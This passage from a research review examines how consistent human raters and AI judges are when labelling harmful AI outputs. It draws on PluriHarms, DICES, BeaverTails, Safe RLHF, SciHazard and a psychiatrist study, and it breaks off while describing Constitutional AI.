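| PluriHarms, scores from 0 to 100 | at least 39% | at most 7 | at most 15 |
| DICES, hidden score | 32% | 9 | 20 |
| DICES, unsafe or not | 19% | 18 | 39 |
| Jafari and colleagues, severity of harm | 19% | 18 | 40 |

The rater numbers in the table are estimates calculated from published figures, and the studies themselves don't report them. The estimates assume that different raters judge different items, as in most crowdwork, and that the final label is an average, such as the share of raters who say "unsafe". For the conversations that experts had graded, the DICES estimate for unsafe-or-not labels would be 20 raters instead of 18.

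According to Aroyo and colleagues, most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. Five raters would give a reliability of about 0.54 for the unsafe-or-not labels in DICES and at least 0.76 for the graded scores in PluriHarms. Graded scores may need fewer raters because they keep information that a yes/no label discards. But the two datasets also differ in their items, raters and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in reliability comes from the scale.

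The residual is the largest component in DICES, at 40 to 43%, and may be the largest in PluriHarms too. Differences in rater severity account for almost a third of the variance in DICES, but Van Doren and Ford found that raters varied only about an eighth as much as prompts did. DICES probably exaggerates severity because one "yes" out of 16 was enough for an unsafe rating and because its raters came from two countries. PluriHarms gave examples for 0 and 100, which may have helped its raters use the scale in the same way.

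Developers can reduce the effect of severity without hiring more raters. If each rater has judged many items, a statistical model can estimate how strict each one is and adjust the labels. Removing severity completely from the hidden scores in DICES would reduce the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.80 from nine to about five. The adjustment requires a record of who gave each label, which many published datasets leave out. Raters must also have judged enough of the same items to distinguish a strict rater from one who received worse items.

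Ignoring who gave each label can also make an evaluation look more certain than it is. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used DICES-350 to simulate a comparison between two AI models. One model's ratings came from the human data unchanged, and the other's had 30% of the responses altered at random. With 5,000 human ratings, and accuracy measured against the majority label, the p-value was 0.019 when the test treated the raters of each conversation as unrelated people. It rose to 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, when the test accounted for the same people having rated every conversation.

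In that simulation, the reliable comparisons that needed the fewest ratings in total used 40 or 100 ratings per conversation, depending on the measure. These numbers are much higher than those in the table because they serve a different purpose, which is to spread a fixed number of ratings across conversations so that a test can tell two models apart. When only 20% of the responses were altered, the accuracy measure could not distinguish the models even with 50,000 ratings.

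Pandita and colleagues also used a large set of social media comments to simulate the more common arrangement, in which each group of raters labels a different batch of items. For several measures, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500, because a strict group shifts every label in its batch in the same direction.

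## Whether the same rater gives the same judgment twice

No rater judged the same item twice in DICES-350 or PluriHarms, so neither can show how much of the disagreement between raters is momentary error and how much reflects lasting views. Studies that have the same raters judge the same items again can estimate this.

The calculation needs only two rates. A rater's own two labels for an item differ because something changed between the two occasions. Labels from different raters differ for that reason too, but also because raters have lasting differences in strictness and opinion. For safe/unsafe labels, therefore,

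share of disagreement due to inconsistency = how often raters contradict themselves / how often they contradict each other

If different raters disagree on 40% of items, and each rater changes their own judgment on 10% when asked again, inconsistency accounts for a quarter of the disagreement. If raters change their own judgments on 40% of items, inconsistency accounts for all of it, and the raters have no lasting differences.

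### Asking again about hate speech

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had bilingual crowdworkers label 96 English and German texts as hateful or not, then label the same texts again two to eight weeks later. The 22 raters who finished both rounds and passed every attention check repeated their own label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Two different raters agreed 64.2% of the time (Fleiss's kappa 0.28). Raters' inconsistency with themselves therefore accounts for 25.5/35.8, or 71%, of the disagreement between raters.

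The two kappas also give approximate variance shares. About 28% of the variance in the labels comes from the texts, 21% (0.49 minus 0.28) from lasting differences between raters, and 51% from individual raters' inconsistency. The average of three raters' judgments would therefore have a reliability of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the average of three judgments from the same rater.

One rater repeated only 20% of their labels. Random clicking would have produced about 50%, so this person probably reversed the two options in one round, perhaps because the researchers had shuffled the order. Even without that rater, average self-agreement would be only about 77%.

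Raters saw half of the texts in the other language the second time, but this did not make them less consistent. Their agreement with their own earlier labels also did not keep falling as the gap between ratings grew from two weeks to eight, although there were few data points. If raters had been gradually changing their minds, longer gaps should have produced more changed labels, so most of the inconsistency was probably momentary.

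The majority verdict of all 22 raters was more consistent than a typical rater's, but it still changed on roughly one text in nine (88.4% unchanged, kappa 0.77). The variance shares above predict almost exactly this level of agreement, about 88%.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 American crowdworkers judge 50 posts twice, two weeks apart. Earlier raters had disagreed about whether these posts were offensive. *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (2021) reports a much larger comparison, in which 5,981 tweets were each labeled twice by the same rater and another 53,831 were each labeled by two different raters.

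| Study | Same rater agrees | Different raters agree | Share of disagreement due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | 74.5% | 64.2% | 71% |
| Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| *Retweet communities* | 88% | 79% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. In all three studies, more than half of the disagreement between raters would remain even if the raters had no lasting differences. The small studies used hard or disputed texts and lightly supervised crowdworkers, which may explain their higher shares. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran report that experts under closer supervision reached a self-agreement kappa of 0.89 when they labeled abuse in conversations with chatbots.

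Researchers rarely measure whether raters give the same judgment twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. In most of the 56, raters answered the repeated question in the same session, when they may have remembered their first answer.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues hoped repeating items could also help explain why raters disagree about particular ones. If raters contradict each other but not themselves, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. To test this, two language researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The classifications did not predict the agreement figures, and the two researchers barely agreed with each other (a kappa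 of 0.26 for the offensive posts).

The failure does not refute the idea, because the test was weak. With 16 raters, one item's self-agreement rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so chance alone would have put many items in the wrong category. Repeat ratings from a small team are too few to classify a single prompt reliably, though they can describe a dataset as a whole.

### Disputed moral choices

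People are also often inconsistent in moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88% of the time in controversial cases. They were also less consistent on choices that took them longer or that they found harder.

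These percentages look better than the hate speech figures partly because they measure something different. Someone who picks patient A on 80% of occasions has a stability of 80%, but two random answers from that person will differ 32% of the time. Based on the published averages for the controversial kidney choices, two answers from one person differed about 20% of the time, compared with 40 to 50% for answers from two different people. Inconsistency within each person therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the disagreement, and lasting differences between people account for a larger share than they did for hate speech.

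In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others changed their answers with no visible pattern. A developer might want to keep the later answers of someone who has thought the matter through, but would have no reason to prefer either answer from someone who was tired. Often, the developer can't tell from the choices alone whether a person reconsidered or was tired.

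The strength of a rater's preference partly indicates whether they will give the same judgment again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better". The judgments were about chatbots' use of personal information, not harm, but they lend some support to Anthropic's decision in 2022 to discard the weakest grade of preference, even though this removed the closest calls.

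### Missing opinions and opinions formed on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the ratings used in training don't express a preference at all. They draw on survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave when asked again later, and he concluded that many had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked for one. For example, people judge a medical treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

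To apply this to AI training, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one rater gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Example | One rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | a friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
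| Opinion formed on the spot | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | a reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Real but unsettled preference | a reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 | 1 |

Each kind calls for a different remedy. Developers should discard or downweight ratings from people with no opinion, because these ratings contain no information about values. Opinions formed on the spot contain some information, but the score for the reply about Kanye West depends on whether the rater first thinks of it as balanced or evasive, so developers should ask about those qualities separately. Artifacts come from a confusing task or an inattentive rater, so developers should fix the task or screen the raters. Only real preferences justify methods that try to represent the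 range of people's values.

The distinction is useful, but the 44 cases can't show how common each kind is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and did not publish how many identical repeats raters scored alike, so the 44 could be a small or a large share of the total. They acknowledge that they can't estimate base rates among consistent responses.

The researchers also used judgment to sort the cases. They took the type of content into account, so their finding that all 18 cases of generic small talk fell under "no opinion" follows almost automatically from how they sorted. A rater who moves the slider carelessly would produce the same scores for "Hello" as one who has no opinion about greetings. All 25 "no opinion" cases involved small talk or factual questions, and only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so PRISM offers little evidence that people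 lack opinions about harm.

The paper's broader figures exaggerate how often raters contradict themselves. It states that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they had rated, but "similar" referred only to the prompts. Of the 136 conflicting pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, 135 had identical prompts and only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater had scored two different answers, which a careful rater should often score differently.

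### One request in two wordings

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that were nearly the same. A program that measures similarity of meaning found seven pairs, and one researcher judged that three of them made the same request in different words. Across these three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

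The 16.7% is an average over pairs that differ a great deal.

| Pair | Average scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Nearly all raters considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, which left little room for inconsistency. Without them, the share rises to 23%. The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Raters scored the first 15 points higher on average, perhaps because raising power output sounds more like an operator's goal than rapidly increasing reactivity does. The app pair provides the best evidence of inconsistency, because the two prompts have almost equal average scores, yet more than a fifth of raters scored them very differently.

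Even there, the design can't show that the wording caused the difference. Each rater saw each version once, so a 30-point gap could come from the wording or from the momentary variation that makes people label identical posts differently. Ghafouri and colleagues overstate the result when they call the gaps "direct evidence" of opinions formed on the spot. Isolating the effect of wording would require showing some raters the identical prompt twice and checking whether rewording produces larger gaps than repetition does. A follow-up survey of 15 people did not include this comparison either.

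In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, for example by asking for more graphic cruelty to a cat. Raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. One rater gave the milder prompt 100 and the more graphic one 6, which is hard to explain as a considered view.

These four pairs also inflate the paper's overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, which is 36% (240 of 673 pairs of scores). That rate includes every gap of at least 15 points, even when the prompts differed in harm. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, the rater had scored the more harmful prompt higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues expected.

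### Whether consistent raters are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and raters' inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average scores. The researchers conclude that treating all raters equally makes the combined verdicts too permissive.

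Their measure of inconsistency doesn't involve repeated judgments, however. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for random prompts scored by the same rater

But prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a request to stalk someone will have a higher variance than one who marks both as terrible. The measure therefore penalizes raters for making careful distinctions as well as for being careless.

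It can also make strict raters look consistent. Someone who scores everything near 100 has little variance within any theme, and dividing by the rater's own baseline only partly corrects for this. Suppose most people would score three harmless prompts at 10, 20 and 30 and three prompts about weapons at 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater adds 30 points to each but can't go above 100, so all three weapons prompts get 100. A lenient rater subtracts 30 and gives them 40, 50 and 60. The strict rater's measured inconsistency for weapons is zero and the lenient rater's is not, although neither changed their standard. This probably explains some of the correlation of −0.65.

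The 18.6% also appears to combine two results. In the simulation in the paper's appendix, panels of five raters decided whether each of the 150 prompts was harmful. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or almost 19%. Removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on only 17, or 11%.

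Some verdicts will change because so many of the prompts are borderline. If the raters who remain after filtering are stricter on average, prompts near the threshold will become "harmful" whether or not those raters are more reliable. Adjusting for raters' strictness before filtering would show how many verdicts change because of inconsistency itself, and removing a random half of the raters would show how many change by chance.

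### Carelessness and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that their raters were inconsistent because they weren't paying attention. They reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who passed attention checks and handled clear items well, and that it varies with wording and type of content. The first part of the reply is only moderately strong, because a rater can pass a check with an obvious answer and still skim a subtle prompt.

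The delayed studies provide better evidence that difficulty probably explains more of the inconsistency than carelessness does, at least among raters who take the task seriously. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran got similar results when they included raters who had failed attention checks, so this screening removes little of the inconsistency. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and people went back to change it less than 2% of the time, even on controversial cases. Accidental choices therefore can't explain why participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time.

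Another objection is that a reward model could account for inconsistency by including a separate noise level for each rater and each item, and learning less from the unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data, and that if a rater prefers answer A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be reasonable. But they reply that a developer can't tell from a noise level whether to discard a rating, rewrite the question or keep the rating as a real minority view. They add that the noise isn't symmetric, because inconsistent raters are more permissive.

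The argument about remedies is convincing, since no statistical adjustment can recover an opinion that the rater never had. The argument about asymmetry is much weaker, because it relies on the same flawed measure of inconsistency and because a model that estimates each rater's severity would already account for a 13-point difference in average scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

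Repeated ratings also can't show whether raters understand the question the same way. One rater may take "harmful" to mean illegal and another may take it to mean dangerous. Each could give the same answers every time, and their disagreement would look like a lasting difference in values even though it came from reading the question differently. To find such cases, researchers have to interview raters or test whether particular items work differently for different groups of raters.

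Collecting repeats is cheap by comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, in a later session where possible and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is only enough to identify the least consistent raters. A rater with a true self-agreement of 75% could easily score from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats. Combining all 500 repeats in the example would give a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is precise enough to estimate how much of the disagreement in the whole dataset comes from raters contradicting themselves.

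## Whether experts and detailed rules raise agreement

Developers can try to raise agreement among raters by writing more detailed rules or hiring experts. Detailed rules have raised agreement in several projects, partly because raters no longer have to decide the hardest questions themselves. The evidence that experts raise agreement is weaker. Three psychiatrists who rated the same AI answers agreed no more than crowdworkers usually do, and in the DICES dataset, safety experts rated far more conversations unsafe than crowdworkers did.

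### Two months of stricter rules

The largest rise in agreement comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of answers that a small language model gave to provocative prompts. At first, its about 70 full-time raters decided in a single step whether an answer was safe and how it ranked against other answers to the same prompt. The raters and the researchers disagreed about to what extent a false answer counts as harmful, and about how an AI model should handle topics such as gun control. For the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch of labels.

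Ji and colleagues then split the task in two. Raters first labeled each answer safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, as in Safe RLHF, and then ranked the answers. Over two months, the share of inspected labels that the researchers agreed with rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

Ji and colleagues say that splitting the task raised agreement by about 15%. If they mean percentage points, that is more than half of the rise. But other things changed too. The labeling company's own checkers reviewed every label before the researchers saw it, and they took raters' questions to the researchers almost daily. The researchers also accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they sampled. The final range of 88–92% is close to that threshold, so the company may have learned what the researchers would accept.

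The raters had already passed a test that required them to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. About 70 of roughly 200 candidates passed. If those who passed then agreed with the researchers on only 60–70% of real items, the test items were probably much clearer.

Raters' agreement with the researchers also differs from their agreement with each other. The larger version of BeaverTails has about 3.3 raters per answer. Dai and colleagues, from the same team, published similar figures for Safe RLHF.

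| Dataset | What raters judged | Percent agreement | Kappa (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | safe or unsafe | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | which answer is less harmful | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | which answer is more helpful | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| Safe RLHF | which answer is less harmful | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Safe RLHF | which answer is more helpful | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF | which answer is better overall | 61.7% | 0.23 |

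The conversions assume 50% chance agreement for choices between two answers. For the safety labels, 55% of which were "unsafe", chance agreement is 51%.

Raters in BeaverTails agreed much more about the safety labels than about the rankings, even though differences in how strict raters are should matter less when they choose between two answers. The 14 categories gave everyone roughly the same threshold for calling an answer unsafe, while the ranking instructions were vaguer. If two answers were similar, raters were supposed to prefer the one that was more neutral, better supported or less legally risky, and otherwise to use their best judgment.

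The rule that a safe answer must rank above an unsafe one should have raised agreement on the rankings, because raters who saw the same safety labels would automatically agree on every pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. If just 22% of the pairs were like this, agreement on the rest would have been 50%, no better than guessing.

Some BeaverTails rules settle small points, such as that "brb" is not foul language. Others involve political or moral choices. A false answer counts as unsafe only if it concerns personal safety, law or morality, so an invented account of what happened on 6 January 2021 passes as safe. The category that covers arson and street shootings also includes "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations". Raters who follow that rule will agree that an answer urging people to join a peaceful march is unsafe, but many people elsewhere would disagree with them.

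### Splitting harm into simpler questions

The last row of the table comes from Safe RLHF, where Dai and colleagues also had raters give a single overall preference between answers instead of judging harm and helpfulness separately. Agreement among the raters fell to 61.7%. In spot checks of a tenth of the data, the researchers' approval rate also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%.

The serial killer prompt from the first section shows why. Two raters may agree that the detailed answer is more helpful and the refusal less harmful, yet choose different answers overall because one of them cares more about helpfulness. This is a rater-by-item interaction, since their priorities affect the choice only on prompts where harm and helpfulness conflict. Asking about helpfulness and harm separately removes the conflict from the labels, but somebody still has to decide how much harm to accept for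 the sake of helpfulness. In Safe RLHF, the developers make that decision by setting a limit on the average harmfulness score.

Having raters judge harm separately raised agreement by a modest five to seven percentage points. Raters in BeaverTails also judged harm separately, but they agreed on only 60.9% of their harm rankings, slightly below the agreement on overall preferences in Safe RLHF. The choice of answers and raters therefore matters about as much as whether harm is judged separately.

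In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise judged AI answers to 173 high-risk science questions. They scored each answer on two parts of harm, executability (how complete and workable it was as instructions) and net-new risk (how much dangerous knowledge it added to what is already public), and then on overall harm. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk, but only 0.57 for overall harm.

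Li and colleagues attribute the low value to experts weighing the two parts differently. For example, experts may disagree about whether exact steps for something minor are worse than a vague theory of something catastrophic. The experts gave the overall score after working through both parts, so they probably hadn't misunderstood the answers, which supports this explanation.

Li and colleagues also combined the separate scores into a composite, which had the highest alpha of all, 0.83. The formula is

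composite = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where *E* is executability and *N* is net-new risk, each from 1 to 4. *R* is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it did not, and *H* is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. Three AI models set *H* by majority vote, with human experts deciding only ties and refusals.

This alpha overstates the experts' agreement, because the same *H* multiplies all three experts' scores. If the questions were spread evenly over the five severity levels, experts who picked *E* and *N* at random would still produce an alpha of about 0.65. The real inflation was probably smaller, because all 173 questions were high-risk and *H* would have varied less. The formula also gives executability and net-new risk equal weight and leaves the seriousness of the outcome mostly to AI models, so the experts no longer have to make the judgments on which they seem to have differed.

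Such careful rating is also slow, averaging 1.47 hours per answer, not counting review. At that rate, the 42,000 harm choices in Anthropic's core dataset from 2022 would take one expert about 31 years of full-time work.

### Raters' own views and a company's policy

The meaning of low agreement depends on what the raters were asked to do. In 2021, Röttger, Vidgen and two colleagues distinguished descriptive from prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In the descriptive approach, researchers ask for raters' own views and expect them to differ, so the labels can show the range of opinion. In the prescriptive approach, researchers ask raters to apply one policy and try to keep personal views out of the labels, which can then be used to train a model to apply one standard consistently.

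In descriptive work, raters give their own views, so a kappa of 0.3 may accurately reflect disagreement in the population, and training raters until they agree would destroy the information the researchers wanted. In prescriptive work, raters apply a policy, so the same kappa means that the policy is unclear or that raters aren't following it. BeaverTails is clearly prescriptive and PluriHarms is mostly descriptive. Anthropic's 2022 data are harder to classify because Anthropic asked for raters' intuitions but then trained a single reward model on the answers as if they reflected one standard.

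Instructions don't necessarily stop raters from applying their own views. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people judged AI-generated images for harms such as violence and stereotyping, and left 5,372 comments. An automatic classifier found moral language in 24% of the comments but none in the instructions. Raters called distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality. They also judged the prompts, although they had been told to concentrate on the images.

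Agreement was slightly lower where raters appealed to disgust or to care for others in their comments, which suggests that these reactions affected some labels. The comments can't show how often personal views changed a label, because a third of the raters left no comments and a rater can express disgust and still apply the rules.

The raters also scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The published agreement scores are 0.57 for their own reactions and 0.66 for their predictions of others' reactions, although the text describes raters as more consistent about their own. If the scores are right, asking people to predict how others would react may raise agreement without any extra rules.

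### Three psychiatrists and one scoring guide

Mental health is a good test of whether expertise produces agreement, because psychiatrists share training and clinical guidelines. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scoring guide, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then independently scored 360 AI answers on eight scales, without knowing which model had written each one.

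| Scale | Single-rater ICC | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
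| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every scale runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but the paper is inconsistent about the two harm scales. In the scoring guide, a 1 for severity of harm means death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. But Jafari and colleagues treat high scores as more harmful when they discuss the results. They conclude that Rater C, who gave the highest harm scores and the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries, consistently judged the answers most harshly.

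The scoring guide is almost certainly right, because otherwise Rater C's average of 4.73 would mean that most answers were likely to cause death or irreversible harm. Rater C was therefore the most lenient of the three on harm and the strictest on boundaries. A rater's severity can evidently depend on the question, so a statistical adjustment for severity has to be separate for each scale.

The coefficients for harm may also be low partly because the harm scores varied little, with most near the top of the scale.

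### Severity and interaction on one scale

The boundaries scale measures how clearly an answer states the AI model's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. Jafari and colleagues report that Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Rater A gave a 4, which is close to the 92% expected if the two raters' scores were unrelated.

Most of the disagreement on this scale therefore comes from differences in severity, meaning that some raters score more harshly than others. The variance of the three raters' averages is 0.82, while the published scores suggest that the variance within a single rater's scores was about 0.3 to 0.6 on average. If so, severity accounts for roughly 60 to 70% of the total variance, differences between the answers for 9%, and the residual for 20 to 30%. Removing severity would raise the ICC from 0.09 to between 0.2 and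 0.3, which is still low because a rater who gives nearly every answer the same score does little to rank them.

Interviews revealed the reason for the gap. Rater C gave high scores only to answers that reminded the user they came from an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that no scoring guide could settle.

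The guide probably made the conflict worse, though. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as clearly stating the AI's role and recommending care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor, avoids diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Raters would probably show high agreement on two separate yes/no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the referral, because they could check both against the text. The company would still have to decide, as a matter of policy, whether an answer needs a disclaimer.

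Disagreement also varied by topic. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for an answer were from their mean, averaged over all eight scales. The distance was 0.60 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations and for answers about suicide, 0.57 for self-harm, 0.56 for delusions and 0.46 for ADHD. The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics, but the differences are small on a five-point scale. Each topic had only 36 answers, and the reported test (p = 0.02) compares suicide with ADHD, which are near opposite ends of a list of ten topics. A test on two topics picked in advance would be more convincing. The measure also includes scores for empathy and listening, so it doesn't show that the psychiatrists disagreed most about harm.

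### Whether more psychiatrists would help

Three raters are too few to establish Jafari and colleagues' claim that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve such disagreement. The variance in severity among psychiatrists in general could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. The published confidence intervals for the ICCs are narrow (0.05 to 0.12 for boundaries, for instance), apparently because they reflect the large number of answers but not the small number of psychiatrists.

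Larger panels would make the average score more repeatable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 42 psychiatrists for boundaries and 10 for active listening. Panels of that size are impractical for most projects.

The claim is more convincing if "resolve" means finding a score that experts would accept. The average of Rater A's 4 and Rater C's 2 is 3, which the guide describes as a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive answer, but neither rater saw the answer that way. A panel of 42 would estimate the average opinion more precisely, but it would not settle whether a disclaimer is necessary.

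Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so the study can't separate lasting views from momentary error, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. Rater C's consistent scores and the interviews are good evidence of a lasting view about boundaries. There is no comparable evidence for the harm scales. The psychiatrists may have been inconsistent in their own scoring there, as the hate speech raters often were.

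The study also doesn't show that calibration fails. The psychiatrists had 90 minutes of it, while the BeaverTails raters had two months of rejected batches and almost daily questions. Jafari and colleagues object that longer discussion could produce conformity instead of independent professional judgment. This is a good reason to limit discussion if a company wants to know what psychiatrists think, but not if it wants them to apply its policy, because then conformity is the aim.

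### Experts and the crowd in DICES

DICES-350 has expert labels and ratings from 104 crowdworkers. An in-house safety expert labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts then verified the label. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" when the crowd did not on 30% of the conversations (about 105), and the reverse was true on 4% (about 14).

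Most of this gap exists because the experts were stricter. They labeled conversations "unsafe" at a rate 26 percentage points higher than the crowd did, so the two groups would have disagreed on at least 26% of the conversations even if they had ranked them identically. The other eight points come from disagreement about which conversations are worse.

The majority rule contributes to the gap because it counts a conversation as safe even if 45% of raters called it unsafe. Lowering the threshold to a third of raters would bring the crowd's rate closer to the experts', and a developer could do that without collecting new labels.

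The 105 conversations that the experts labelled unsafe and the crowd labelled safe may include both mistakes by the crowd and cases where company policy differs from public opinion. The experts may well recognise coded insults or dangerous advice that others overlook. But they also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are partly based on what the company's policy intends. Where that policy is stricter than public opinion, the crowd's "safe" labels accurately reflect what most of these raters thought. How often the experts agree with each other is also unknown, because they checked colleagues' labels instead of rating the conversations independently.

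### When higher agreement means better judgment

Agreement is good evidence of better judgment when the question has an answer that someone can check. People can check whether instructions for a chemical procedure would work, so the high agreement on executability in SciHazard is encouraging. To test AI judges, Li and colleagues altered temperatures, concentrations and other critical values so that the instructions would fail, then looked at whether the harm scores fell. Giving human experts the same test would show whether they agree because they understand the chemistry or because detailed answers look dangerous.

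On contested questions, a rise in agreement may show only that raters have learned the policy. This is still useful, since a company can't apply its policy consistently if its raters each follow their own. Critics can also find a written rule and argue for changing it. But when a rule is flawed, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. The BeaverTails rules list hydrochloric acid among controlled substances, so raters who applied them literally would all flag a chemistry teacher's question about diluting it. Adding more raters, or AI judges that apply the same rule, would not correct the error.

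To measure how much of the agreement depends on the policy, researchers would have to collect labels for the same items under different instructions and count the verdicts that change. Dai and colleagues collected separate and combined judgments but published only the agreement rates. Those rates are not enough, because instructions can change verdicts while barely changing agreement, as Twitter's definition did in the experiment by Ross and colleagues.

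A cheaper check is to give a sample of items to raters who have never seen the policy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's answers.

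## AI models as substitutes for human raters

A company that wants every label to follow one written policy can give the policy to an AI judge instead of training people to apply it. The judge can process hundreds of lines of rules for every item, and it doesn't need retraining when the rules change. In one direct comparison, AI judges applied a long policy more consistently than people did. But different judge models often disagree, and rewording a judge's instructions can make it much stricter. Judges that agree may also be making the same mistake.

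### From labels to written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic model to be harmless without human labels of harm. They wrote a list of roughly ten principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a provocative prompt, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it to train the model further, as in ordinary RLHF.

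The researchers first checked whether models could recognise harm. They wrote 438 pairs of answers and decided which answer in each was more helpful, honest or harmless. When the largest models reasoned before choosing, they came close to matching reward models trained on several hundred thousand human choices.

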